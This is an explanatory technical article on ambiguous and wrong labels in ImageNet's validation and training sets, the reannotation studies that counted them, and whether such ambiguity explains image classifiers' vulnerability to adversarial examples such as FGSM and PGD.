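# Ambiguous labels in ImageNet-style benchmarks and the adversarial vulnerability of image classifiers

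## Image classifiers, their labels and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns one name from a fixed list of classes, such as "strawberry" or "school bus". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure tunes the weights on photographs that people have labelled. ImageNet, a large collection of such photographs, has been the main benchmark for classifiers since the early 2010s. Many of its photographs fit more than one class, but the benchmark stores only one label for each. An attacker can easily make a classifier name the wrong class by changing a picture's pixels so slightly that a person sees no difference. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. One proposed explanation traces adversarial examples to the benchmark's use of a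 single label per photograph.

### One label per photograph

ImageNet takes its structure from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy, so that a whippet is a kind of dog and a dog is a kind of mammal. Most research uses ImageNet-1k, the version from an annual competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers picked 1,000 WordNet concepts as classes so that no class is an ancestor of another. For example, "dog" cannot be a class because "whippet" is one. Since 2012, 120 of the classes have been dog breeds. The rule prevents one class from including another, but a photograph can still contain objects from two classes, and two separate WordNet entries with nearly the same meaning can still both be classes.

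For each class the organisers then searched Flickr and other image search engines using the WordNet synonyms, longer phrases such as "whippet dog", and translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, saw the candidate pictures next to the definition of that one class and answered whether each picture contained such an object. The organisers encouraged them to accept a picture regardless of clutter, partly hidden objects or the number of objects in view. A picture entered the dataset once a convincing majority of voters agreed. Harder classes required more votes, perhaps five for a Burmese cat but far fewer for a cat. Since 2012 the dataset has contained 1,281,167 training images, with 732 to 1,300 per class, plus 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images.

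The search query therefore fixes the label before anyone looks at the picture, and the workers only confirm or reject it. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) shows a photograph of a desk that ImageNet labels "monitor". The paper's annotators, who saw several candidate names at once, also accepted "desk", "computer keyboard", "mouse" and "lamp". Some of its other examples contain a single object with two names, because the class list has both "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and both "laptop" and "notebook". ImageNet's procedure also produces plain mistakes, since a worker who sees only the proposal "quill" may accept a picture of a feather boa.

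Each image was given only one label because naming every object in more than a million pictures, with 1,000 classes to check, would have been very expensive. Russakovsky and colleagues acknowledged the drawback, giving the example of an image labelled "strawberry" that contains both a strawberry and an apple. The competition therefore let a program submit five guesses per image and counted the answer as right if any of them matched the label. Under the stricter top-1 score, which looks only at the first guess, "apple" is an error. The organisers also inspected 1,500 test images and found five wrong labels, a precision of 99.7%, but they were checking only whether the recorded label fit, not whether other labels would fit too.

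A valid label is a class name that a careful person would accept as correct for the image, and an ambiguous image is one with more than one valid label in the benchmark's list. The number of ambiguous images annotators find depends on the question they are asked. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that annotators consistently accept several labels for one image when asked the original yes-or-no question, but select substantially fewer when they must choose the main object from several names at once. Beyer and colleagues report that about 29% of the images they re-annotated have several objects or synonymous classes.

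### From pixels to probabilities

A classifier receives a photograph as a list of numbers, one brightness value between 0 and 1 for each colour of each pixel. At the common input size of 224 by 224 pixels, that makes 150,528 numbers. The network turns them into one score per class. These scores, the logits z_1, …, z_K, can be any real numbers, and a function called the softmax converts them into probabilities that sum to one:

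p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The class with the largest logit also has the largest probability, and it is the classifier's answer.

Training compares these probabilities with the recorded label y through the cross-entropy loss:

loss(x, y) = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

The loss is small when the recorded class has probability near one and grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. Its gradient with respect to the logits is p_y − 1 for the recorded class and p_i for every other class i. A training step moves against this gradient, so it raises the recorded class's logit in proportion to 1 − p_y and lowers every other logit in proportion to that class's probability.

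In a made-up case with three classes, a network gives a photograph of a desk the logits 2, 1 and 0 for "monitor", "keyboard" and "mouse", which the softmax converts to probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the recorded label is "monitor", the loss is 0.41, and the gradient step pushes the monitor logit up with strength 0.33 and the keyboard logit down with strength 0.24. If a nearly identical photograph is labeled "keyboard", the loss is 1.41, and the step pushes the keyboard logit up by 0.76 and the monitor logit down by 0.67 on the same scale. Both labels are valid, but the two photographs push the same weights in opposite directions.

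In both cases the target is a hard label, which gives all probability to one class. A soft label spreads the probability over several, for instance half to "monitor" and half to "keyboard". ImageNet supplies only hard labels. *Confident Learning* (2019) points out that this format requires mutually exclusive classes. With a hard label the loss never reaches zero, because the softmax never gives any class a probability of exactly one. Training therefore keeps pushing the model towards the recorded class, though less strongly as it goes on.

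### Adversarial examples and how attackers find them

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues drew attention to the vulnerability of neural networks to altered images. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) summarizes that work, reporting that people could not tell the altered ImageNet pictures from the originals and that the same altered picture often fooled networks with different designs or different training images.

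The usual formal definition, which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, state in general form, starts from an image x that the classifier f correctly assigns to class y. An adversarial example for x is any image x′, with pixel values still between 0 and 1, such that

f(x′) ≠ y and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The number ε is the perturbation budget, and the double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the change. Two norms are the most common in the literature. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For ImageNet, Croce and Hein use budgets of 4/255 in L∞ and 3 in L2. Under the first, an attacker can shift every value by up to four of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Under the second, an attacker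 can turn three pixels from black to white or make a fainter change over the whole picture. Each budget allows some changes that the other doesn't, since turning three pixels from black to white exceeds the L∞ budget, and changing all 150,528 values by 4/255 has an L2 size of about 6.

Attackers find such images with the mathematics of training, turned around. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, whereas an attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels to raise it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, does this in one step:

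x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(x, y))

The gradient shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel value raises the loss, and the attack moves every value by the full ε in the direction that raises it. Each change is tiny, but there are a great many of them and they all push the loss up. An ε of 0.007 was enough to change the classification of an ImageNet photograph by GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time. The method is designed for speed, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses, and does not search for the smallest change that works.

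Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. If a step takes the image outside the budget, the attack projects it back to the nearest permitted point. PGD often starts from a random point within the budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD 100,000 times on individual images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They took this as evidence that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

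The same authors made PGD the core of a defence. Adversarial training replaces the ordinary training problem with a nested one:

minimise over the weights: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y) ]

In practice the trainer attacks each batch of images with PGD and then updates the weights on the attacked versions, still using the label y that the dataset records for each original photograph. Goodfellow and colleagues, who had trained on FGSM images three years earlier, compared this kind of training to a labeller who copies labels from nearby points.

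Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically; one maximises the cross-entropy and the other a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the image that alters the classifier's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds on it.

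### Robust accuracy and weak attacks

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still gets right under attack within the budget. Its theoretical counterpart is adversarial risk, the probability that an input has a misclassified point within the budget. In the notation above, and writing c(x) for the true class of x, the definition that Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, use is

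adversarial risk = Pr over x [ some x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε has f(x′) ≠ c(x) ]

This assumes that every input has one true class. On ImageNet, the recorded label is used in place of c(x) for every image, including ambiguous ones.

Adversarial risk depends on whether a misclassified point exists. An experiment can only show whether a particular attack found one, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a weak attack gives a loose bound. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten classes, scored 87.3% on unaltered images. With the same weights and perturbation budget, it scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty steps. Training against a weak attack can mislead in the same way. With large budgets, networks trained only on FGSM images showed no robustness to PGD. In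 *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018), Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues describe an attack as a tractable substitute for adversarial risk and warn that a model may come to do well on the substitute alone.

Much larger errors come from gradient masking, where a defence hides the gradients that attacks use. The softmax can cause this. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 leaves every answer of the classifier unchanged, but it pushes the top probability so close to one that the computer rounds the gradient of the cross-entropy to zero, and PGD has no direction to move in. Croce and Hein traced the apparent strength of one CIFAR-10 defence to this effect. The classifier kept 79.67% accuracy under their cross-entropy version of PGD but 40.22% under AutoAttack. Another classifier's accuracy dropped from 89.48% to zero between the same two attacks. The discrepancy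 is usually small for adversarially trained networks. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put PGD scores about one percentage point above AutoAttack's.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of those completely and the seventh partly. They also listed signs of masked gradients, such as a one-step attack beating a many-step attack, an attacker without access to the network's weights beating one who has it, or an attack failing even when it can change the image without limit. A year later, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) still wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that most papers proposing defences were quickly shown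 to be incorrect. The warning also applies to label-based defences, because changing the training targets can change the scale of the logits, which can mask gradients.

### The argument from ambiguous labels

The explanation examined here uses three more terms. The label distribution, p(y|x), is the probability of each class given the image, and researchers often estimate it by asking many people to label the image. The Bayes-optimal classifier picks the most probable class for every input, which gives it the lowest possible error. Interpolation means fitting every training label exactly, including the wrong ones, which large networks can do.

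Two papers make claims related to parts of this argument. Paleka and Sanyal prove a link between interpolation and adversarial risk under label noise, where recorded labels differ from the correct ones. The label of an ambiguous image, by contrast, may be valid and still conflict with the labels of similar images. Kamberov (2025), in *Doppelgangers and Adversarial Vulnerability*, argues that for some classification problems no classifier can be robust to a certain kind of perceptually close input, because the classes themselves are ambiguous.

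1. Many ImageNet images are ambiguous: they have several valid labels.
2. ImageNet records one hard label for each image, so similar images carry different labels and the training answers conflict.
3. A classifier that learns from conflicting answers departs from the Bayes-optimal classifier. In some regions of the space of possible images it gives an answer other than the most probable one.
4. Attackers exploit those departures. They start from an image that the classifier gets right and search within the budget for a point where its rule is wrong.

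Cleaner labels or more data should therefore make classifiers less vulnerable. Cleaner labels would remove the conflict, and more data would give the classifier better evidence of how often each label occurs for a given kind of image, bringing its decision rule closer to the Bayes-optimal one.

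## How many ImageNet images have more than one valid label

Since 2020, several teams have re-examined ImageNet's validation images, and the share they report with more than one valid label ranges from 11.0% to 33.3%. The estimates differ partly because the teams looked at different images and partly because they used different criteria for a valid label.

### Ambiguity and error

Many ambiguous images show several objects. In *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) examine a photograph of a cluttered desk from the class "computer mouse" and find objects from at least eleven other classes, including a keyboard, a monitor, a printer and an iPod. Objects from some classes rarely appear alone. Beyer and colleagues found a monitor in 87% of the "desktop computer" images and a keyboard in 78%.

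A picture of a single object can be ambiguous too, because some classes overlap. Some are synonyms, such as "laptop" and "notebook". "Sunglass" and "sunglasses" are duplicates by accident, because WordNet defines "sunglass" as a convex lens for starting fires, but the pictures collected for that class show sunglasses. Other classes are nested. An agaric is a kind of mushroom, for example, and both elephant classes overlap with "tusker". "Cardigan" and "wool" overlap only partly, since some cardigans are not wool. The organisers did not allow one class to be an ancestor of another, but this rule covers only the links that WordNet records. Kisel and colleagues' 2024 audit lists 151 classes, in 48 groups, that are near-synonyms, contain one another, are parts of one another or mostly occur together.

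Annotators without specialist knowledge often can't tell similar species apart. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) changed one label from "Saharan horned viper" to "sidewinder" after tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. The two snakes evolved separately but look almost identical to a non-expert. For the 2024 audit, an expert on the weasel family checked four validation classes and found correct labels on 68% of the "mink" images, 44% of "weasel", 32% of "polecat" and 2% (one of fifty) of "black-footed ferret". Most of the supposed black-footed ferrets are domestic ferrets. Adding more non-expert votes does not help, because non-experts tend to make the same mistake. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) summarises a wider check, in which ecologists reviewed 13,450 images in 269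 mostly wild-animal classes and found 12% mislabelled, with error rates above 90% in some classes.

Finally, some labels are obviously wrong. One validation image labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge and a cliff. The class "tiger cat", which WordNet defines as a cat with a striped coat, contains many photographs of tigers, although "tiger" is a separate class.

The cluttered desk and the sunglasses are ambiguous, since the recorded label is valid and so are others. The bridge and the sidewinder are labeling errors, because the snake belongs to one species whether or not the annotator can name it. But a photograph doesn't always show enough to identify the species. The weasel expert marked 30% of the "mink" images as undecidable, for reasons such as the animal being too far away or its distinguishing features being hidden. The best available answer for such an image is a probability for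 each species, so it makes sense to count it as ambiguous. The distinction matters for the argument about adversarial examples because a corrected hard label fully fixes an error, while any hard label for an ambiguous image leaves out other valid labels.

### Toy guns, mirrors and tiny objects

Volkov and colleagues had to keep revising annotation rules they had expected to write in advance, because annotators kept asking questions such as whether a toy gun is a gun. They decided to label an imitation with the class it imitates and add the tag "rendition", which also covers drawings and sculptures. Every image of a triceratops gets the tag because no living one can be photographed. The crowd workers in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, by contrast, were told to select only photographs and leave out drawings and paintings. A drawing of a tabby cat therefore has a valid label only under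 Volkov and colleagues' rules.

Another recurring question was whether reflected objects, such as a face in a mirror, should count. Volkov and colleagues count reflections and give them their own tag, even when the object itself is outside the picture. One photograph labelled "barbershop" also receives the label "television" for a set that appears only in the mirror.

Very small objects caused more trouble. The team first asked for every visible object, and annotators gave a photograph of a balloon the labels "minivan" and "car wheel" for things a few dozen pixels across, which a person can recognise only by zooming in and guessing from context. The number of labels therefore depended on how hard each annotator looked. The team then limited the rule to objects that stand out on first viewing. The narrower rule is also more useful for the present argument, because a balloon picture with a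 tiny car in it is unlikely to appear in ImageNet's training set as "car wheel". The extra label therefore adds to the count of ambiguous images without adding much conflict between training labels.

Annotators also relied on context to label two validation images that show white cream on skin. They called one "body paint" because of the festival-like background and the stripes on the face, and the other "sunscreen" because the woman is on a beach in a bikini. Volkov and colleagues concede that either label could fit both pictures.

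### The 2020 reannotations

Nobody can keep 1,000 classes in mind while looking at a picture, so the reannotation teams of 2020 used existing classifiers to generate a short list of labels for each image and asked people to judge those labels.

Beyer and colleagues began with 19 models. Five computer-vision experts labelled 256 images as a reference, and the team searched for the group of models whose proposals were most often right while still covering at least 97% of the experts' labels. They chose a group of six, which proposed an average of 7.4 labels per image. The team kept the original label where all six models agreed with it, which left 24,889 of the 50,000 validation images for people to judge. Five raters looked at each of these, with up to eight candidate labels shown at once, and answered "yes" or "no" only if they were 95% sure, and otherwise "maybe". A statistical model then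 combined the answers, giving less weight to raters who seemed to err more often. For animals, the original ImageNet label counted as a sixth rater's vote.

The resulting set, called ReaL for "reassessed labels", has 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The team discarded the other 3,163 images because none of their proposed labels was accepted. Scored as if they were a classifier's answers, the original ImageNet labels were right on 90.02% of the remaining images, slightly less than two classifiers of the time.

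In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues sampled 10,000 validation images, ten from each class. They combined each image's original label with the top five predictions of ten models, which gave about 14 possible labels per image. Nine crowd workers judged each label separately, using ImageNet's original yes-or-no question. For nearly 40% of the images, they accepted another label at least as often as ImageNet's own. For the 6,761 images where more than one label seemed possible, the team then showed a new group of workers the most plausible labels together and asked them to pick one label for each distinct object and identify the main object.

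Annotators judged by majority vote that 2,156 images contained objects from more than one class. In 650 of these, most annotators chose a main object that didn't match the ImageNet label. One typical image is labeled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, but people see a military uniform first. Clear errors were much rarer, making up 2.7% of the sample. No annotator accepted the original label for 150 images, and none chose it in the second round for another 119.

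### ReImageNet

The most thorough count so far is ReImageNet, which Volkov and colleagues published in August 2026. The team recruited and trained seven annotators, who labelled all 50,000 validation images. They worked through the classes in related groups, with a median of seven classes per group. Before labelling a group, they studied its images, consulted references such as the wildlife site iNaturalist, and wrote a working definition of each class. While labelling, they could see the top 20 predictions from OpenCLIP, a model that matches images with text, and they drew a box around each object.

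They found more than one valid label for 16,666 images, or 33.3%. About half of these have exactly two labels, and 970 have six or more. The original ImageNet label is among the valid ones for 15,279 of the 16,666, so for most ambiguous images the original label is correct but incomplete.

The team estimates that about 12% of the original labels are incorrect. Of the affected images, 2,763 have one valid label that differs from the recorded one, and 1,387 have several valid labels, none of which is the recorded one. These two groups make up 8.3% of the validation set. The remaining 1,886 images, or 3.8% of the set, contain no object from any of the 1,000 classes.

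Both headline figures depend on choices about the class list. When a class's pictures plainly did not match its WordNet definition, the annotators preferred to rename the class and keep the pictures, which lowers the error count. For example, the class "ear" is defined as a spike of grain, but most of its images show corn. For synonyms, the annotators always chose the same name, so a photograph of only a laptop counts as having one label even though "laptop" and "notebook" are both valid. To that extent, 33.3% is too low. On the other hand, the figure still reflects an early instruction to label every visible object. The annotators are also not wildlife experts. A second round of checking was still under way at publication, though the team expected only minor changes.

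An earlier stage of the same project gave similar results. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, March 2026) reannotated 31,250 validation images from 625 classes and found more than one valid label on 37.9% and none on 4.3%. It left out most of the wild animals that require an expert to identify. This probably explains the higher rate of multiple labels, since photographs of household objects and clothes tend to include other such items. To test how reliable careful annotators are, the study had them recheck images where the chatbot model GPT-4o disagreed with the new labels, without knowing which answer came from the model. In about half of these cases, they adopted its answer or added it to their own.

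### Why the counts differ

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues made another count in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), using trained human labellers. According to the documentation of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library that distributes their labels, 67 ImageNet models supplied candidate labels for 20,000 validation images, and experts marked each prediction as correct or incorrect. Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller made a further count in a 2021 project on label errors. They used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels, then asked five crowd workers about each. Volkov and colleagues tabulate the numbers behind all the earlier rates.

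| Reannotation | Images in the count | Who judged them | Images with several labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller | 5,440 with suspicious labels | Crowd workers | 597 (11.0%) |
| Beyer and colleagues | 50,000, of which people saw 24,889 | Crowd workers | 7,443 (14.9%) |
| Shankar and colleagues | 20,000 | Trained experts | 3,657 (18.3%) |
| Tsipras and colleagues | 10,000 | Crowd workers | 2,156 (21.6%) |
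| Volkov and colleagues | 50,000 | Trained annotators | 16,666 (33.3%) |

The 11.0% is a share of the images that an algorithm flagged because their labels looked wrong, not of all ImageNet images. The algorithm may never flag a photo of a desk with a mouse and a keyboard on it if the photo is correctly labelled "desk".

The 14.9% is too low because Beyer and colleagues halved their work by not showing raters the images on which all six classifiers agreed. If all six named the dog in a photograph, the sofa behind it went unlabeled. Of the images that raters did see, 29% had more than one valid label. That is close to ReImageNet's figure for the whole set, although the classifiers' disagreement had already marked these images as harder. For *Unlocking ImageNet's Multi-Object Nature*, Chen, Harun and Kanan (2026) had a doctoral student check ReaL's labels against 250 images. They estimate that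 ReaL lacks at least one valid label on roughly 15% of the validation set, and that 64% of the images it discarded do contain an ImageNet object. Both estimates are rough because the student checked only 50 images in each category.

Tsipras and colleagues told their annotators to choose one label per object. This excludes cases where two labels fit the same object, such as the sunglasses and the laptops, so their 21.6% measures pictures with several objects, with parts such as a car's wheel counted separately. They and Shankar's team also offered people only labels that a classifier had proposed or ImageNet had recorded. The rate can vary a good deal even within one team's work. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of 30.0% by Shankar and colleagues from a separate sample of 1,000 images.

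Error rates vary just as much. In the tabulated counts, Shankar's reviewers rejected the original label on 2.3% of the images they labeled, ReaL's annotators on about 10%, and Tsipras's on 15.3%. The last figure is much larger than the 2.7% of clear errors in the same study because it includes every image for which annotators preferred a different label, such as another breed of terrier. Summaries of the Northcutt project give its estimate of the validation set's error rate as 6% in one place and about 20% in another. The counts fit the 6% estimate only if the 597 images with several valid labels are included as errors.

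In a 2024 audit, Kisel and colleagues compared the earlier reannotations. More than one study had reviewed 57.2% of the validation images, and the studies gave identical labels to only 33% of the validation set. On the images where they agreed, the original label was correct almost 94% of the time. Overall, the evidence suggests that between a fifth and a third of validation images have more than one valid label, with the higher end applying if secondary objects count whenever a person would notice them.

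### What corrected labels do to accuracy

With several labels per image, the usual scoring rule counts an answer as correct if it matches any of them. On ReImageNet, the gain in accuracy from this rule depends strongly on how the model learned. EVA-02, a leading classifier trained on ImageNet's own labels, rises only from 91.33% to 91.38%, and the other models that rely on those labels gain between 0.7 and 1.2 percentage points. Multimodal language models (chatbots that accept pictures) gain far more. GPT-5.4 rises from 72.5% to 77.6%, and the open model Qwen3-VL from 71.0% to 77.0%.

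The March study reported changes between −0.1 and +1.4 points for the models that rely on ImageNet's labels and up to +10.8 points for the multimodal ones. Its scoring was more generous than that of Volkov and colleagues, because it accepted any answer on the 4.3% of images with no valid label, while they dropped such images.

In the March study, EVA-02 scored about 90% with either the original or the new labels, but its answers were right under both for only 84% of images. Under the new labels, it gained credit for naming valid objects that ImageNet had not recorded and lost credit for answers that had matched wrong labels. On the ReImageNet images whose single valid label differs from the original, EVA-02 gives the corrected answer 35.6% of the time and GPT-5.4 does so 46.1% of the time, although EVA-02 is 16 points ahead where the old and new labels agree. This suggests that classifiers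 trained on ImageNet learn some of its labeling mistakes.

Models still make some real mistakes after labels are corrected. In *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), Vasudevan and colleagues examined the remaining mistakes of a few top models and judged nearly half of them to be valid answers. Human reviewers found another 40% obviously wrong.

Test sets that reuse ImageNet's classes also inherit its labelling problems. To estimate how common wrong labels are in these sets, Volkov and colleagues took images on which GPT-5.4 and an unrelated model agreed, and counted how often the shared answer contradicted the label. On six derived test sets this happened 1.7 to 5.8 times as often as on ImageNet with corrected labels. For ImageNetV2, a 10,000-image replication of the validation set, the difference implies at least 436 wrong labels. The estimate assumes that the two models are as reliable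 on the derived sets as on ImageNet, which is doubtful for a set like ImageNet-A, whose makers chose photographs that classifiers get wrong. Accuracy is also 11 to 14 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on the original validation set, and Anzaku and colleagues attribute a substantial part of this drop to ImageNetV2's larger share of images with several valid labels.

### The training labels

All of these human counts concern the validation set, but the argument from ambiguous labels is about what a classifier learns from the 1.28 million training images. No team has reannotated those images by hand, and Volkov and colleagues explicitly make no claim about them.

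The training set probably has problems similar to those in the validation set, because the organisers collected both by nearly the same procedure and used the same class list. In the 2024 audit, OpenCLIP was about 13 percentage points less accurate on the 151 problematic classes than on the rest, in both sets. It classified 36% of the training images labelled "laptop" as laptops and 45% as notebooks. It also classified 24% of the "tiger cat" training images as tigers.

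However, the two sets differ in some classes, because the organisers gathered the validation images up to three years later. The training images for "canoe" mainly show canoes, but the validation images all show kayaks. In the "planetarium" class, 34 of the 50 validation images show the same building in Buenos Aires, while the training images show a much broader range. The validation figures are therefore a reasonable guide to the training set as a whole, but a poor one for some individual classes.

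Machine-generated labels give a more direct estimate. *Re-labeling ImageNet* (2021) used a strong classifier to label regions of every training image, but no one checked by hand how many images were ambiguous. Chen and colleagues later produced an explicit list of labels for each image. Their program divides an image into likely objects, and a small classifier labels each one. Counting only labels with a probability of at least 0.5, they found that 20.5% of the training images had two or more.

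That number could be too low or too high. The program gives each region one name, so it misses synonyms and often misses parts such as car wheels. It also adds wrong labels. Chen and colleagues inspected validation images where the program had added labels to ReaL's and found that 26% of the additions were wrong, most often because the object belonged to no ImageNet class and the program gave it the closest available name.

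Searches for wrong training labels are also indirect. Beyer and colleagues trained a model on nine tenths of the training set at a time, had it predict the labels of the remaining tenth, and removed every image whose label did not match the prediction. This removed about 10% of the images, a mixture of bad labels, ambiguous pictures and the model's own mistakes. *Confident Learning* reports a human check of 500 training images that an algorithm had flagged. Reviewers found several valid labels, a problem with the class definitions or a plain error in 58% of them, so the algorithm had wrongly flagged the other 42%.

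Duplicates are the clearest evidence of conflicting training labels. Kisel and colleagues' 2024 audit found 5,836 training images that are pixel-for-pixel identical to at least one other training image, and most of them have a different label from their copy. These images make up less than half a percent of the training set. A classifier gives the same answer to identical inputs, so no classifier, however large, can match every recorded label when copies are labeled differently.

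## What a classifier learns from images with several valid labels

ImageNet's training labels do conflict, at least in places. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, a classifier trained on conflicting hard labels still learns the Bayes-optimal rule, which always picks the most probable class. This contradicts the argument from ambiguous labels, according to which such training produces a worse rule. Real classifiers do fall short of the Bayes-optimal rule, and ambiguity makes some of their failings worse, but it isn't enough to cause them.

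### The lowest possible loss

Imagine an endless supply of nearly identical pictures of a desk with a computer mouse on it. The dataset records 60% of them as "desk" and 40% as "mouse", and both labels are valid. If a network gives the two classes the probabilities q_desk and q_mouse, its average cross-entropy loss on these pictures is

average loss = −0.6 log q_desk − 0.4 log q_mouse

If 60% of the pictures showing both a desk and a mouse are labelled "desk" and the rest "mouse", a network that gives 99% to "desk" and 1% to "mouse" on all of them has an average cross-entropy loss of 1.85, because its loss is very large on every picture labelled "mouse". An even split lowers the average to 0.693. The lowest possible average is 0.673, which the network reaches by giving 60% to "desk" and 40% to "mouse".

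The gradients give the same result. A picture labeled "desk" contributes a gradient of q_desk − 1 to the desk logit, and a picture labeled "mouse" contributes q_desk. The average is 0.6(q_desk − 1) + 0.4 q_desk = q_desk − 0.6, which is zero only when q_desk is 0.6, the true share of "desk" labels.

The same holds for any image x and any number of classes. With p(c|x) for the label distribution and q_c for the network's probabilities,

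expected loss = −Σ_c p(c|x) log q_c = −Σ_c p(c|x) log p(c|x) + Σ_c p(c|x) log [p(c|x) / q_c]

The first sum on the right is the entropy of the label distribution, which the network can't change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. This follows from log t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = q_c / p(c|x) gives Σ_c p(c|x) log [q_c / p(c|x)] ≤ Σ_c (q_c − p(c|x)) = 0, and the divergence is the negative of the left side. The loss is therefore lowest when q equals the label distribution, and the network's top answer is then the most probable class. A classifier can in principle learn the full soft distribution from hard labels alone.

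In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) start from the same expected loss to argue for training on label distributions collected from people. They collected these distributions for the small pictures in CIFAR-10. They point out that recording only the most common label is optimal only if every other label has zero probability. If every one of the desk pictures were labelled "desk", a network trained on them would learn to be almost certain of "desk". Its top answer would still be Bayes-optimal, but its confidence would be too high.

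ImageNet's labels come from search queries, which often do not match the most prominent object in the image, as Volkov and colleagues note. A classifier trained on these labels learns how often each query returned a given kind of picture. People asked to name what is in the picture might give a different distribution of labels, with a different most common label. A classifier can therefore be close to Bayes-optimal for the recorded labels but far from it for people's answers, or vice versa.

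Trained classifiers seem to learn something like a distribution over labels. Anzaku and colleagues tested 315 ImageNet models by checking as many of each model's top-ranked classes as the image had valid labels. Even models trained with one label per image tended to rank several valid labels near the top. A model might do this only because certain objects often appear together, ranking "keyboard" highly whenever it detects a monitor. The team therefore also cut objects out of ImageNet pictures and pasted two to nine of them at random onto a black background. The models still recognised several objects at once, though less accurately than in ordinary photographs. Results varied widely between models. One that ranked 56th on ordinary accuracy came third on this test, and it had been trained with labels for individual patches of each image as well as for the whole. These tests measure the order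 of the classes, so they do not establish that the probabilities match the true shares.

Some classes overlap so much in the data that even the best possible classifier could do little better than guess between them. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* reports pairs of classes for which annotators accept both labels on images from either class. On some of these pairs, no model did much better than chance, probably because the image searches used to build the dataset had returned overlapping sets of pictures. Models did well on other pairs, which suggests that the searches had returned distinguishable pictures for each class, even though annotators could not tell the classes apart.

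### Where real training falls short

A real dataset has a limited number of pictures of any one kind. If it contains 25 of the desk pictures, each recorded as "desk" with probability 0.6, then "mouse" is the more common label whenever 12 or fewer say "desk". The chance of that is

Σ_{k=0}^{12} C(25, k) · 0.6^k · 0.4^(25−k) ≈ 0.15

where C(25, k) is the number of ways to choose k pictures out of 25. A classifier that learns the majority label would then give the less probable answer about 15% of the time. With 101 pictures the figure is about 2%. With five, it is about 32%.

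Ambiguity makes this mistake more likely because it brings the labels' shares close together. If the dataset recorded "desk" 90% of the time, 25 pictures would lead the classifier to choose "mouse" less than once in a million times. The mistake also adds the least error where it is most likely. Choosing "mouse" on 60–40 pictures raises the error against recorded labels from 40% to 60%, but only from 49% to 51% on 51–49 pictures. ImageNet has up to 1,300 training images per class, but they vary widely, and how many of them count as "similar" depends on what the network has learned.

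Ambiguous images might also reduce accuracy on clear ones. In *Phantom of Benchmark Dataset*, Chung, Park and colleagues trained networks on small two-class tasks and then added ambiguous images to the training set. In one task, clear cases were frogs with four legs and tadpoles with none, and everything in between was ambiguous. Accuracy on clear test images was 85% without the ambiguous images and 76% when the team split them at random between the two classes. With unlimited data, random splitting would teach the network to give each class equal probability for half-grown frogs, without changing its answers on clear cases.

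However, that test set had only 100 images, so the drop amounts to nine pictures. Results were erratic on another task, sorting damaged cars from undamaged ones. Accuracy fell from 91% to 90% when all the ambiguous images were split between the classes, but to 74% when only a quarter of them were. The largest and most consistent drops came from a task that separated pandas from raccoons, where the "ambiguous" images were red pandas. Red pandas are a third species and neither label is valid for them, so this task is better evidence about wrong labels than about ambiguous ones.

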